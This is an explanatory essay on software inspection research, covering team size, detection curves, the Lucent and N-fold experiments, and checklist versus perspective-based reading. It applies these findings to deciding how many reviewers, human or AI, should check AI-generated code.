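# How many reviewers, and what ways of reading, make checking AI outputs effective

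## What is software inspection, and what can it teach about checking AI outputs?

Software inspection is a planned reading of program code, or of a document such as a design or a test plan, by people other than its author in order to find defects. Engineers at IBM developed the method in the early 1970s. Over the following decades, researchers tested the effects of changing the number of readers, the instructions they followed, and whether they met to discuss their findings. AI models now write code and much else faster than people can read it, and other models can do some of the reading. Anyone who sets up such checking has to decide how many reviewers to use, how they should read, whether they should confer, and which outputs a person should see. The inspection experiments can inform these decisions because they tested answers to much the same questions.

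### Fagan's procedure

Michael Fagan moved from hardware engineering to software in 1971. Hardware engineers looked for mistakes before production because an error that reached silicon meant scrapped parts. In software, as Fagan (2002) recalls in *A History of Software Inspections*, people took rework for granted, and estimates of it ranged from 30% to 80% of all development effort. For three and a half years, he had teams at IBM read designs and code in an organised way, measured the results, and repeated the process with different numbers of inspectors and different roles. He published the results in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*.

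The procedure starts with an overview, in which the team learns what the work is for. Each member then prepares alone, studying the material along with a ranked list of the error types found in recent inspections and a checklist of clues for spotting them. At the team meeting, one member, usually the programmer who will write or has written the code, paraphrases the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others look for errors. When someone spots one, the moderator notes its type and severity and the reading continues. The team does not look for solutions during the meeting. Afterwards the author repairs everything on the list, and the moderator checks the repairs. If the repairs change more than 5% of the material, the team inspects all of it again.

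Fagan considered four people a good size for a team: the moderator, the designer, the coder and a tester, each reading from the vantage point of that job. He wanted the moderator to come from an unrelated project, to be more objective. He recommended sessions of no more than two hours, because teams find fewer errors after that. His suggested pace for operating systems and similar code was 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At that pace, a thousand lines would take four people about 59 working hours in total, excluding repairs.

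The argument for spending so much on inspection was that repairing an error early costs 10 to 100 times less than repairing it late. Fagan's best reported result came from a business program at the insurer Aetna, where inspections caught 82% of all errors found by the end of six months' use. In one IBM systems project, the figure was about two thirds. Both results come from single projects and were reported by Fagan, who invented the method.

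Two decades later, Porter, Siy and Votta (1995) reviewed earlier studies in *A Review of Software Inspections* and concluded that these studies often overstated the benefits of inspection and understated the costs. Inspection takes up working hours and also delays the project. One release of AT&T's telephone-switch software could need about 1,500 inspections, each with four or more participants, and the researchers estimated that inspections had stretched one such release from 60 weeks to 70. They also objected that people rarely asked whether a group meeting was necessary, or whether every part of every document needed inspecting.

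By then several variants had altered one part or another of Fagan's design:

- In active design reviews, which Parnas and Weiss proposed, reviewers answer questionnaires that only careful study of the document can answer, and several small meetings on single topics replace the large one.
- In N-fold inspection, from Schneider and colleagues, several teams inspect the same document independently and one moderator merges their lists.
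- Phased inspection, from Knight and Myers, is a series of short inspections, each aimed at one class of defect, with repairs in between.
- Two-person inspection, from Bisant and Lyle, reduces the team to the author and one reviewer.

Votta suggested dropping the meeting and having the author collect each reviewer's findings separately. Fagan had observed that reviewers found far fewer errors during preparation than in the meeting, but Porter and colleagues report that later studies found the reverse.

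### From inspection to code review

Most software companies never adopted the full procedure, or abandoned it, because developers complained that it took too long and that meetings were hard to schedule. They now use a much lighter process, usually called code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) describe how it usually works in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. An author submits a proposed change to the shared code, known as a pull request. One or more reviewers read the changed lines individually, when it suits them, and attach comments. The author revises the change until someone accepts or rejects it.

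In *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects*, Rigby, German and colleagues (2014) measured how far this had moved away from inspection. They studied the mailing lists of six large open-source projects, including the Linux kernel and the Apache web server. Where review came before acceptance, the median change was 11 to 32 lines long, depending on the project. Five of the six projects had a median of two reviewers per change. The first reply typically came within two to seven hours, and the review finished in one or two days. Reviewers also chose what to read. On the operating system FreeBSD, 66% of proposed changes received no reply, compared with 3% on Subversion, a version-control tool.

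These numbers describe what successful projects do, but not how many defects their reviews catch. The projects did not count defects, and the "issues" that Rigby and colleagues counted instead include questions and misunderstandings. The figure of two reviewers also leaves out anyone who read a change, found nothing and stayed silent, because the mailing list has no record of them.

The purpose of review has changed too. Reviewers on these projects like to discuss how to solve a problem, and companies also use review to spread knowledge of the code among their staff. Fagan insisted that an inspection should aim only to find defects, and maintained that adding even one more aim made teams markedly worse at finding them. If he was right, results from inspection experiments may overstate how well ordinary code review finds defects.

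### How to measure a reviewer

A defect is a fault in the work under review that would need correcting. A remark about style does not count. Fagan defined an error more narrowly, as any condition that causes a malfunction or prevents the program from achieving "expected or previously specified results".

Suppose a program consists of thirty functions, small self-contained pieces of code. Ten contain one defect each and twenty are correct. Anna reads the program and flags eight functions, of which six are defective. Ben flags five, of which four are defective. Their lists share three defective functions and no false alarms.

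| | Anna | Ben | Lists pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions flagged | 8 | 5 | 10 |
| Defects found | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| Correct functions flagged | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Recall | 6/10 = 60% | 4/10 = 40% | 7/10 = 70% |
| Precision | 6/8 = 75% | 4/5 = 80% | 7/10 = 70% |
| False-positive rate | 2/20 = 10% | 1/20 = 5% | 3/20 = 15% |

Recall is the share of the defects present that a reviewer finds. Precision is the share of reported faults that are real. The false-positive rate is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer flags as faulty. A group's union recall is the share of the defects present that at least one member reports, here 70%. Anna and Ben never met; someone merged their lists. Researchers call such a group a nominal team. A meeting should be compared with a nominal team, because a group that talks for two hours ought to do better than the same people's merged lists.

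Ben's reading added one defect to Anna's six. How much a second reader adds depends on that reader's skill and on how much the two readers' findings overlap. The pair would have found all ten defects if Anna had missed all four of Ben's, but only six if she had already found them. If the two missed defects independently, Ben could expect to catch 40% of the four that Anna missed, for an expected total of 7.6. Reviewers who tend to miss the same defects would find fewer. Pooling the readers' reports also combines their false alarms. Accepting only the reports that both readers made would remove every false alarm in this example but cut recall to 30%.

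Precision does not carry over from one setting to another, because it depends on how common defects are. If Anna kept the same recall and false-positive rate but read a thousand functions, ten of them defective, she would find six defects and raise 99 false alarms. Her precision would drop from 75% to under 6%.

How much precision a reviewer needs is a question of costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, trained an AI reviewer for code at OpenAI and deliberately gave up some recall to make its reports more reliable, on the grounds that developers ignore a noisy tool. They put the value of showing a report to a developer as

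P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

In an invented example, catching a real defect early saves an hour, checking any report takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to losing five minutes. A report is then worth showing if its chance of being right exceeds 15/65, or about 23%. If catching the defect early saves eight hours instead, the threshold is about 3%.

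Recall is the hardest of these figures to obtain, because it requires knowing about the defects that everybody missed. Fagan called it "error detection efficiency", and his 82% at Aetna counts only errors found within six months, so any found later would lower it. Even in a carefully built test set, the labels can be disputed. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, gave AI reviewers 90 AI-written patches, or small repairs to a program, which test suites had sorted into correct and wrong. When they rechecked the labels against written rules, they changed 11 of the 90, mostly because a test had required a detail that was not in the original request.

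### Why the old questions have returned

Code review worked tolerably while writing code took longer than reading it. *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (Lamb, 2026) describes how that changed at Apache DataFusion, an open-source database engine. Pull requests awaiting a decision rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and one account submitted 12 in under three hours. Preparing a change used to take enough work to show that its author was serious. Now a short instruction to an AI agent produces one, but reviewing it takes as long as ever.

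Large companies report the same pressure. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the lines of code in each change that a person merged grew by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer by 51%, while the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at another large company in the summer of 2026. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review, and 56% said AI-assisted writing had made it harder to keep up, while 22% leaned the other way. Only 9% of the people invited took part, so the exact percentages are uncertain. Better evidence that AI is the cause comes from *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), which compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. After firms adopted coding agents, reviews took longer and drew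 more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

The obvious remedy is to have models do the reading. Shen and colleagues paid $23.30 for 270 reviews by Claude Opus 5.5, about nine cents each, and $1.23 for 270 by the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, less than half a cent each. Ten independent readings of a patch were extravagant when Schneider and colleagues proposed N-fold inspection, but they now cost less than a dollar with the more expensive model.

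In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 82% of developers had used AI for review, and they reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who had not. The most likely reason is that people with the heaviest load turn to AI first. Still, the result gives no sign that simply adopting an AI reviewer, however it is used, is enough to lighten people's load.

### Where the comparison may fail

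The inspection experiments weighed the benefit of each extra reader against that person's salary. With a model, the reading costs almost nothing, and the expense shifts to sorting real defects from false alarms. A conclusion like the one from Lucent, where researchers varied the size of inspection teams, may therefore not hold for AI reviewers even if it is right about human readers. A model, unlike a person, can also reread the same code with no memory of the first reading. Experiments would need to measure whether that second reading is more like adding a second reader or like using the first one again.

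Fagan took his moderators from unrelated projects, but an AI reviewer is often the same model that wrote the work. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers that Kerner (2026) reported in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, 47% said that their organisations relied on AI agents to review code those agents had written (a company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey). At OpenAI, the same underlying model writes code and reviews it. Trębacz and colleagues found that this reviewer caught a larger share of known defects in code written by people than in code written by the model. The model may overlook its own kind of mistake, but it could equally be that the defects left in its code are harder to see. The test also covered only defects that people had already confirmed.

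Most of the evidence concerns code, but many AI outputs are not code. Fagan's teams also inspected designs in English prose, test plans and manuals, but they had a higher-level document that stated what the work was supposed to do, and they counted any departure from it as an error. An answer to a factual question or a summary of research often comes without such a document, and nobody can run it to see whether it fails. Even in programming, where a specification may exist, checking against it does not catch every problem, and Lamb still sees a good deal of AI-written code that is "correct" but solves a problem nobody has.

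## How many human reviewers are worth having?

Each extra reviewer costs about as much as the one before but usually finds fewer new defects. The best number of reviewers therefore depends on how quickly the new finds drop off and how much harm a missed defect would do later.

### The detection curve

Suppose that every reader has the same probability p of finding any given defect, and that readers work independently. One reader misses the defect with probability 1 − p. Two readers both miss it with probability (1 − p)², and n readers all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one of them finds it is therefore

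1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

which is also the union recall that the group can expect. If p is 0.3, one reader finds 30% of the defects, two find 51% and four find 76%. Each new reader finds 30% of whatever the others have left, so the second adds 21 percentage points, the third about 15 and the fourth about 10.

Boodoo, El Emam and colleagues (2000), in *The Optimal Team Size for UML Design Inspections*, use a version of the formula for readers of unequal skill, in which the chance that everyone misses a defect is (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). They point out that adding any reader with some chance of finding a defect raises the expected number of defects found. There is therefore a best team size only when costs are taken into account.

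Defects also differ in how hard they are to find. If p is 0.55 for half of them and 0.05 for the other half, the average is still 0.3, and one reader still finds 30%. But four readers find 96% of the easy half and only 19% of the hard half, or 57% overall.

| Readers | All defects at p = 0.3 | Half at 0.55, half at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 3 | 66% | 53% |
| 4 | 76% | 57% |
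| 8 | 94% | 67% |

The curve flattens because early readers find more of the easy defects than the hard ones. After one reading, 45% of the easy defects remain, compared with 95% of the hard ones. A second, equally skilled reader finds 21% of what is left. By the time the fourth reader starts, nine in ten of the remaining defects are hard, and that reader finds less than a tenth of what remains. For two readers, the shortfall from the simple formula equals the variance of p across defects, here 0.0625, or about six percentage points. Putting one reader's measured recall into the simple formula therefore overestimates how much a larger group will find.

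### What nine teams found

N-fold inspection, in which several teams inspect the same document separately, shows how far real results depart from the simple formula. *N-Fold Inspection* (Martin and Tsai, 1990) reports a pilot study of the method, using a 22-page requirements document for a railway traffic control system with 99 planted faults. *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (Schneider, Tsai and Martin, 1992) reports a second experiment, with nine teams of three students. One team found 35.1% of the planted faults on average, and all nine together found 77.8%. The formula, which assumes that every fault is equally hard to find and that teams miss faults independently, predicts 98% for nine teams.

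In *The Performance of the N-Fold Requirement Inspection Method*, Kantorowitz, Guttman and Arzi obtained similar results with much shorter documents. Final-year students at the Technion in Israel read either a two-page description of a costume shop's information system, with 18 planted faults, or a three-page description of a missile launcher, with 17. Recall rose from 38.9% with one team to 83.3% with seven for the costume shop, and from 36% with one team to 76.4% with eight for the launcher. Giving students 40 minutes for the costume shop instead of 20 made little difference, so lack of time does not explain what they missed.

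In one of the costume-shop experiments, Kantorowitz and colleagues counted how many of the seven teams had found each fault. No fault appeared on all seven teams' lists, two appeared on six, most appeared on fewer than half, and three appeared on none. The researchers approximated this pattern with a straight line. A team has a 0.9 chance of finding the easiest fault, and the chance falls steadily to zero at a ceiling. No team will ever find the faults beyond it. For final-year students, the ceiling was about 80% of all faults. The average chance of finding a fault below the ceiling is half of 0.9, so a single team should find 36% of all faults on average, close to what the experiments showed. Two teams should find about 50% and four about 62%.

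The ceiling is the weak part of this model. The researchers based it on the faults that the available teams found combined, but a fault that all seven teams missed may be very hard to find rather than impossible. If each team has a one-in-ten chance of finding a fault, seven independent teams will all miss it 48% of the time. A project manager who relied on the ceiling might therefore stop too early. The model's 90% ceiling for professional inspectors is a guess.

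*Improving Software Reliability in Nuclear Power Plants via Diversity* (2025), from Tsinghua University, offers a different explanation for the gap between 98% and 78%, which is that the students' shared training and inspection method gave all the teams the same blind spots. The counts from the N-fold experiments cannot test this explanation, because when all the readers have the same training, a fault that is hard for everybody produces the same pattern as one that is hard only for people with that training. Distinguishing the two requires a different kind of reader. The Tsinghua researchers recruited 23 undergraduates from different majors at Ohio State University and found that teams with mixed majors did not do significantly better than teams from one major, although mixing inspection techniques did help. This is only weak evidence against background as the main cause, since all the students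 had received the same lessons in requirements engineering.

N-fold inspection is expensive. The railway teams had six hours each, so nine teams of three could spend up to 162 person-hours on one document. Martin and Tsai still judged the method cost-effective and suggested it for mission-critical systems, where one missed fault can cost far more than the inspection.

### The Lucent experiment

*An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) is the most direct test of team size. It took place on a working project at Lucent Technologies, where a group was writing a compiler for the company's telephone-switch software. Over 18 months, the group carried out 88 inspections on more than 55,000 new lines of C++. The regular reviewers were 11 developers, six from the compiler project and five from other projects, and six more helped occasionally.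 All the regular reviewers had been with the organisation for at least five years, but few had much experience with C++.

Siy, then a doctoral student, ran the experiment. Whenever a unit of code was ready, typically about 300 lines, he randomly chose the type of inspection and the reviewers. Each session had one, two or four reviewers in addition to the code's author. Units went through one or two sessions, with different reviewers in each. When there were two, the author either repaired the known defects before the second session or had to leave them in place for it. The researchers ruled out two sessions with four reviewers each as too expensive.

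| Sessions | Reviewers in each | Repair between sessions | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | 7 (stopped early) |
| 1 | 2 | – | 26 |
| 1 | 4 | – | 13 |
| 2 | 1 | No | 18 |
| 2 | 2 | No | 15 |
| 2 | 1 | Yes | 5 (stopped early) |
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 4 (stopped early) |

Reviewers read the code alone, without checklists or assigned roles, and then met. Nobody knew how many defects the code contained. The researchers tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, but the lists often had nothing in common, so they compared defects found per thousand lines. They counted an issue as a defect only if fixing it brought the code into line with its requirements or design, or made it more efficient. Defects made up 18% of the issues recorded at the meetings, while 60% concerned readability and coding style, and 22% led to no change.

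In the one-session inspections that Porter and colleagues studied, teams of two and teams of four found defects at the same rate, but a single reviewer did worse than either. At the beginning of 1995, the researchers and the project's managers stopped single-reviewer, single-session inspections because the results so far showed they were ineffective. Porter and colleagues still write in their summary that the treatments "did not significantly influence the defect detection effectiveness". The detailed results support cutting a team from four reviewers to two, as they recommended, but not from two to one.

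The evidence against using a single reviewer comes from only seven inspections, but their timing probably does not explain the poor result. All seven took place early in the project, and code from the first three months yielded a median of 18 defects per thousand lines, compared with 10 later on. The single reviewers should therefore have had more defects than usual to find.

The number of reviewers mattered more than how they were grouped. Two people who reviewed in separate sessions found as much as two who worked as one team, and two pairs found as much as one team of four. Working time rose with the total number of reviewers, with a median of about 22 person-hours per thousand lines across all inspections. Elapsed time did not depend on team size, and the median from the request for an inspection to the end of the meeting was about ten working days for almost every arrangement. The exception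 was two teams of two with repairs in between, which took 20 days and was stopped after four inspections. Authors found the extra round of repairs disruptive, and it did not help reviewers find more defects.

### Why were four reviewers no better than two?

This result is surprising given the detection curve. While reading alone, reviewers in teams of four found as many defects each as reviewers in teams of two. In the typical inspection with either team size, no two reviewers listed the same defect, so four reviewers should bring nearly twice as many defects to the meeting as two.

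Porter and colleagues suggest that the gain was lost in the meeting. Teams of four discarded a larger share of the defect reports that reviewers brought, and they did not make up for it by finding more new defects together. The researchers did not know how many of the discarded reports were real defects. Boodoo and colleagues point out that most issues from individual reading were not true defects, so the larger teams may only have been removing more false alarms, which would leave the missing gain unexplained.

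Chance may account for part of it. Boodoo and colleagues simulated experiments that compared teams of two and four, using the skill levels of 16 professional developers they had tested. The larger teams were better in the simulation, but a standard statistical test detected the difference only 58% of the time with five teams of each size, and 96% of the time with ten. Lucent had more inspections than that, 26 by pairs and 13 by teams of four, but may still have missed a difference. Its teams each read different code, some of which had many more defects, while the simulated teams all read the same document.

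The Lucent researchers had calculated how small a difference they could detect, assuming the code contained 53 to 107 defects per thousand lines. The inspections found a median of 12 per thousand. Unless reviewers missed more than three quarters of the defects, the code contained fewer than the researchers had assumed, which made differences between teams harder to detect. They could therefore have missed a moderate advantage for four reviewers.

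The same group then looked for what did explain the differences between inspections. *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997) presents a statistical model that accounts for about half of the variation in the number of defects found. The model uses the size of the code unit, the part of the compiler it belonged to, and whether each of two particular reviewers, labelled B and F, took part. Adding team size explained almost nothing more (p = 0.61, where below 0.05 conventionally counts as significant). In the model, the presence of B and the presence of F combined accounted for about 25 times as much variation as team size.

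This analysis does not overturn the finding about single reviewers, because its "team size" counts only the people in each session. Of the 30 inspections with one person per session, 23 had a second session with another person, so most of the code in that group had two readers. The model came from a search through many possible factors in the same 88 inspections, and the effect of which part of the compiler was inspected is hard to separate from the effects of who wrote it and when. The difference between the effects of reviewers and team size is large enough to take seriously, but it comes from one project with 11 regular reviewers.

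### When another reader stops paying

Earlier advice on team size was contradictory. Boodoo and colleagues found recommendations ranging from two people to 12. An IEEE standard recommended three to six. Buck's study at IBM found no difference between teams of three, four and five. Weller reported that teams of four were twice as effective as teams of three, but also that three people who prepared slowly could match four who hurried. Some of these writers wanted to find as many defects as possible, while others wanted to find as many as possible per hour of work, so their recommendations aren't directly comparable.

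Boodoo and colleagues chose a measure that includes both the cost of inspection and the cost of leaving defects for later. They defined the efficiency of an inspection as

share of defects found × (1 − inspection time per defect found ÷ later cost per defect).

The later cost covers finding and repairing a defect after the design stage. For a given document, this measure is highest when the following quantity is highest:

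defects found × later cost per defect − total inspection time.

Another reader is worth adding as long as the new defects that reader finds would cost more to deal with later than the reader's time.

Suppose a document has ten defects, each reader needs two hours, and each missed defect adds three hours of work later. If a reader has a 30% chance of finding any given defect, the fourth reader finds about one new defect and saves 3.1 hours. The fifth saves 2.2 hours, slightly more than the reading takes, and the sixth saves only 1.5, so the best team has five readers. If the defects instead vary in difficulty, with a 55% chance of finding each of five and a 5% chance of finding each of the others, a single reader still finds three on average. But the third reader now saves 2.3 hours and the fourth only 1.4, so the best team has three readers.

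Boodoo and colleagues asked 16 developers to inspect an 18-page design for a shop's sales system. The design used diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software, and had 19 defects that were known at the start. Each developer worked alone with a checklist. The researchers then pooled the findings of every possible team of two to 15 developers and calculated which team size was most efficient. They did not have to assume that readers miss defects independently, because the pooled findings included the actual overlap between readers.

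The best number of inspectors depended mainly on the ratio of a defect's later cost to the average time one inspector took to find a defect. The figures below exclude the time needed to repair defects after the inspection.

| Later cost ÷ time to find one defect | Best size without a meeting | Best size with a two-hour meeting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 8 | 5 |
| 7 | 11 | 9 |
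| 10 | 15 | 9 |

Meetings favour smaller teams because every member has to attend. Once the ratio reached four, a team of two was never the best choice under any assumption the researchers tried. They concluded that the advice to use only two inspectors was "far from optimal" for UML designs.

The larger numbers in the table should be treated with caution. Fifteen was the largest team the researchers simulated, so it is the limit of the simulation rather than a true optimum. Teams of 15 drawn from 16 people are also almost identical to one another. None of the 16 had taken part in an inspection before, and weaker readers leave more for the next person to find. More experienced inspectors might reach the stopping point with fewer people.

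The model also leaves out the time it takes to sort through false alarms. At Lucent, only 13% of the issues that reviewers noted while reading alone were true defects, so each one came with nearly seven other remarks. Later readers find fewer new defects, but nothing suggests that they make fewer unnecessary remarks, so the sorting time per new defect rises with every reader. Including this time would make the best teams smaller, perhaps much smaller where programmers have to deal with every remark on their code.

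Biffl and Gutjahr (2001), in *Influence of team size and defect detection technique on inspection effectiveness*, built a similar cost model from a controlled experiment with readers who did not communicate. The benefit of adding an inspector who used the same reading technique fell quickly as the team grew, and eventually it was smaller than the inspector's cost. Beyond a certain size, teams did better with a mix of techniques than with one. This model and that of Boodoo and colleagues give the same stopping rule, which is that a team is large enough when another inspector would cost more than the benefit they add. Using the rule to choose a team size requires local figures for reading time and later costs, which many organisations do not collect.

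### Does it matter more who reads?

*The effectiveness of software development technical reviews* (Sauer, Jeffery and colleagues, 2000) draws on theories of how groups perform and identifies individual reviewers' expertise as the main influence on how well a review finds defects. The article proposes a programme of research and explains earlier results, so support for this claim has to come largely from other people's experiments.

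One reader who finds half of all defects does nearly as well as two average readers who find 30% each and 51% together. Skill also changes how much extra readers help. Boodoo and colleagues calculate that going from two readers to four raises the expected share of defects found from 19% to 34% if each reader finds a tenth of them, but only from 99% to 99.99% if each finds nine tenths. An organisation with weak reviewers therefore has the most to gain from adding reviewers, and also from replacing or training the ones it has.

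Kantorowitz and colleagues roughly measured how far extra reviewers can make up for less experience by repeating their experiments with students who had taken only two basic programming courses. A single team of these beginners found 20.1% of the faults in the missile document and 22.9% in the costume-shop document, compared with 36% and 38.9% for teams of final-year students. Eight teams of beginners together found 62.1%, about what the researchers' model predicts for four teams of final-year students. Two or three more years of study therefore helped roughly as much as doubling the number of people. The model fits beginners less well, though. It predicts 27% for a single team, which is more than the beginners found in either document.

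The Lucent reviewers differed in more than the number of defects they found. H and I raised few issues. J and K raised many, but most were rejected in the meetings. E and G also raised many, mostly about style and maintenance. Any of these reviewers would increase a team's size by one, but the effect on defects found and on time spent sorting remarks would be very different depending on who was added.

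It is less clear how to recognise an expert in advance. All the regular Lucent reviewers had similar backgrounds and at least five years in the organisation, yet two stood out in the statistical model. The researchers had no usable measure of experience, so they could not say what set them apart. Job title and years of service may be poor guides to a reviewer's skill, but a manager could look at past performance, as long as the record distinguishes real defects from other remarks.

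Some of what looks like expertise may be effort. In *Evaluating a Causal Model of Review Factors in an Industrial Setting*, Laitenberger, Leszak and colleagues (1999) examined 340 reviews of specifications, designs and code at a Lucent site in Nuremberg. Reviewers' total preparation time predicted the number of defects found better than document size did. The relationship held for preparation time per reviewer, so it did not come only from larger teams. The researchers could not tell whether adding a reviewer or giving the existing ones more time would help more.

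The effect of preparation time is also hard to measure, because a reader who finds many defects has to spend time examining them and writing them down. Long preparation can therefore be a result of finding defects as well as a cause. The Lucent compiler study left preparation time out of its model for this reason. Only an experiment that assigned different amounts of time at random could separate the two effects.

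### Where today's number came from

The projects that Rigby and colleagues studied typically had two reviewers for a change that needed approval before it entered the shared code. Some projects also let trusted developers add changes first and have others review them afterwards. Those later reviews had a median of one reviewer, counting only the changes that drew a reply, which were between 3% and 8% of changes, depending on the project. Here too, the count leaves out people who read a change but didn't reply.

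A few projects set a required number of reviewers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and the MySQL database project required two for every change, even one from a core developer. On most of the projects, the number was however many people chose to respond. The Nuremberg site also had no guideline. The number there depended on who was available, the project's constraints and the document, and most reviews had three reviewers.

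None of these organisations appears to have chosen its number of reviewers by trying different numbers and counting the defects that escaped. Rigby and colleagues note that using two reviewers agrees with the earlier experiments, but this agreement doesn't test whether two is the best number. A project with two reviewers per change might catch noticeably more defects with three, or miss only slightly more with one, and its records would not show it. The experimental support for two comes mainly from Lucent. The evidence there that one reviewer is too few rests on seven inspections, and the evidence that four is too many may reflect what happened in meetings, which most open-source reviewers never hold.

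Open-source projects may manage with few reviewers because those reviewers are experienced and choose changes in areas they know. When changes were reviewed before being accepted, the most experienced reviewer of a typical change had been on the project's mailing list for about two to three years, depending on the project, compared with nine to 18 months for the change's author. This fits the argument of Sauer and colleagues, but it does not show that the reviewers' experience helped them find more defects.

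The changes are also far smaller than the units at Lucent. At 12 defects found per thousand lines, reviewers would find three or four in a 300-line unit, but only one in about a third of 30-line changes. Shorter changes also take less time to read, so size would not affect the best number of readers if reading were the only work. But each reader also has to put other work aside and understand what the change is for, which takes about as long for a short change as for a long one. For a 30-line change, that time could easily be worth more than a second reading, unless a missed defect would be very expensive.

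## Does a checklist or an assigned perspective help people find more?

Changing how people read can take much less work than adding another reader, because it requires only some training and perhaps slower reading. From the 1990s on, researchers ran experiments in which people searched documents for defects under different instructions. Giving each reader a separate task led to large gains in some experiments and none in others.

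### Five ways of reading

In unaided reading, which researchers call ad hoc reading, reviewers get no advice on how to go through the document and rely on their own experience and habits. The reviewers in the Lucent experiment on team size read this way.

In checklist-based reading, every reviewer works through the same list of questions. Laitenberger, El Emam and Harbich (1999), in *An Internally Replicated Quasi-experimental Comparison of Checklist and Perspective-based Reading*, describe a checklist they wrote for C code at the German company Bosch Telecom. Its 27 questions fit on one page and were grouped by where in the code to look. Reviewers had to check, for example, whether array indices stayed within bounds and whether the code used any variable before giving it a value.

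The same researchers list several weaknesses of checklists. The questions often come from past defects, so readers may overlook new kinds of defects. Checklists often have too many questions, with little explanation of how to answer them, and readers do not have to write down how they reached an answer. Every reader also has to check everything, and the amount of detail can overwhelm them.

Defect-based reading gives each reviewer one class of defect to look for and a procedure for finding it. The original version, designed for requirements written in a formal notation, had one procedure for inconsistent data types, another for safety properties, and a third for ambiguous or missing information.

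In perspective-based reading, each reviewer reads as one user of the document, and must produce something that person would need and answer a few questions along the way. *The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading* (Basili, Green and colleagues, 1996) proposed that a reviewer reading as a tester should write test cases, one reading as a designer should produce a high-level design, and one reading as a user should write a user's manual. Researchers call both this method and defect-based reading "scenario-based" because the reader follows a written procedure, or scenario.

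In usage-based reading, reviewers get a list of use cases, ranked by importance to users. Each use case describes a task that people will carry out with the finished system. Reviewers trace these tasks through the document, starting with the most important. The aim is to use limited time to find the defects that would harm users most, so a simple count of defects is not a fair test of the method.

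### The same document, read two ways

Suppose the requirements for a cinema's ticket machine are as follows:

1. A ticket costs €10.
2. Children under 12 pay half price.
3. Groups of ten or more get a 20% discount.
4. The machine refuses a sale when no seats are left.

A checklist might include these questions: Does every amount have a unit? Do any two requirements contradict each other? Does the document cover errors and failures? The amounts have units, and no two requirements openly contradict each other. The last question reveals a defect, because no requirement covers what the machine should do when a customer's payment fails.

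A reviewer reading as a tester has to write tests for each requirement, including the result a correct machine should give. The first two requirements are easy to test because an adult pays €10 and an eleven-year-old pays €5. For the group discount, the tester tries eight adults and two children, and cannot tell what price to expect. Their tickets total €90, so the group pays €72 if the 20% discount applies to every ticket, but €74 if it applies only to full-price tickets. For the last requirement, the tester tries to buy two tickets when one seat is left. The rule does not stop this sale, so the machine could sell more tickets than there are seats.

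The tester has found two defects but may well miss the failed payment, because no requirement mentions payment failures and so none prompts a test for them. A careful reader with the checklist could also have noticed the problem with the group price, but a reader can easily answer "no" to a question about contradictions after a quick look. The tester has to write down an expected price, and is therefore much more likely to notice that the document allows two.

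The procedure Basili and colleagues gave their testers uses this. While writing tests, the testers ask whether they have all the information they need, whether another requirement would lead to a similar test with a contradictory result, and whether a programmer might interpret the requirement differently.

### Better readers or better teams?

Supporters of perspective-based reading argue that a task such as writing tests forces people to understand the document, so each reader should find more defects. They also argue that readers with different tasks should find different defects, so a team should cover more of the document even if its members find no more individually.

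Laitenberger and colleagues worked out when dividing the defects in this way helps a pair of readers. Suppose a reader with a checklist has the same chance P of finding any defect. A reader with a perspective has a higher chance H of finding the defects which that perspective targets, and a lower chance L of finding the rest. If two perspectives divide all the defects between them, the pair finds any given defect with probability

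1 − (1 − H)(1 − L)

compared with 1 − (1 − P)² for two readers with checklists. The table shows three cases that the researchers simulated, with half the defects belonging to each perspective.

| | Chance of finding own defects | Chance of finding the others | One reader finds | The pair finds | Both readers find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 75% | 25% |
| Perspectives, case A | 80% | 46% | 63% | 89% | 37% |
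| Perspectives, case B | 80% | 12% | 46% | 82% | 10% |
| Perspectives, case C | 60% | 10% | 35% | 64% | 6% |

In case B, each reader finds fewer defects than a reader with a checklist, but the pair finds more than two checklist readers do. Two checklist readers who each found 46% of the defects independently would find only 71% together. In case C, the extra defects that readers find in their own area don't make up for the ones they miss outside it, and the pair finds fewer than two checklist readers do.

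A small overlap between two readers' findings does not mean that they find more defects together, although many researchers had treated it as the reason perspectives should work. In the table, the overlap is smallest in case C, where the pair finds the fewest defects. The overlap can also grow when the team improves. If a tester gets better at finding the defects that tests reveal, some of the extra finds will be defects that the other reader also noticed.

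Because a team also improves when each member simply reads better, team scores alone can't show whether dividing up the work helped.

### One class of defect for each reader

Porter, Votta and Basili tested defect-based reading, in which each reader looks for one class of defect, at the University of Maryland in two runs with 24 students each. The students read a 24-page requirements document for a water-level monitor and a 31-page one for a car's cruise control. Those using defect-based reading found a larger share of the defects than either unaided readers or readers with a checklist. Basili and colleagues put the improvement at about 35%. The checklist readers did no better than the unaided ones. *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) summarises this experiment and eight later ones.

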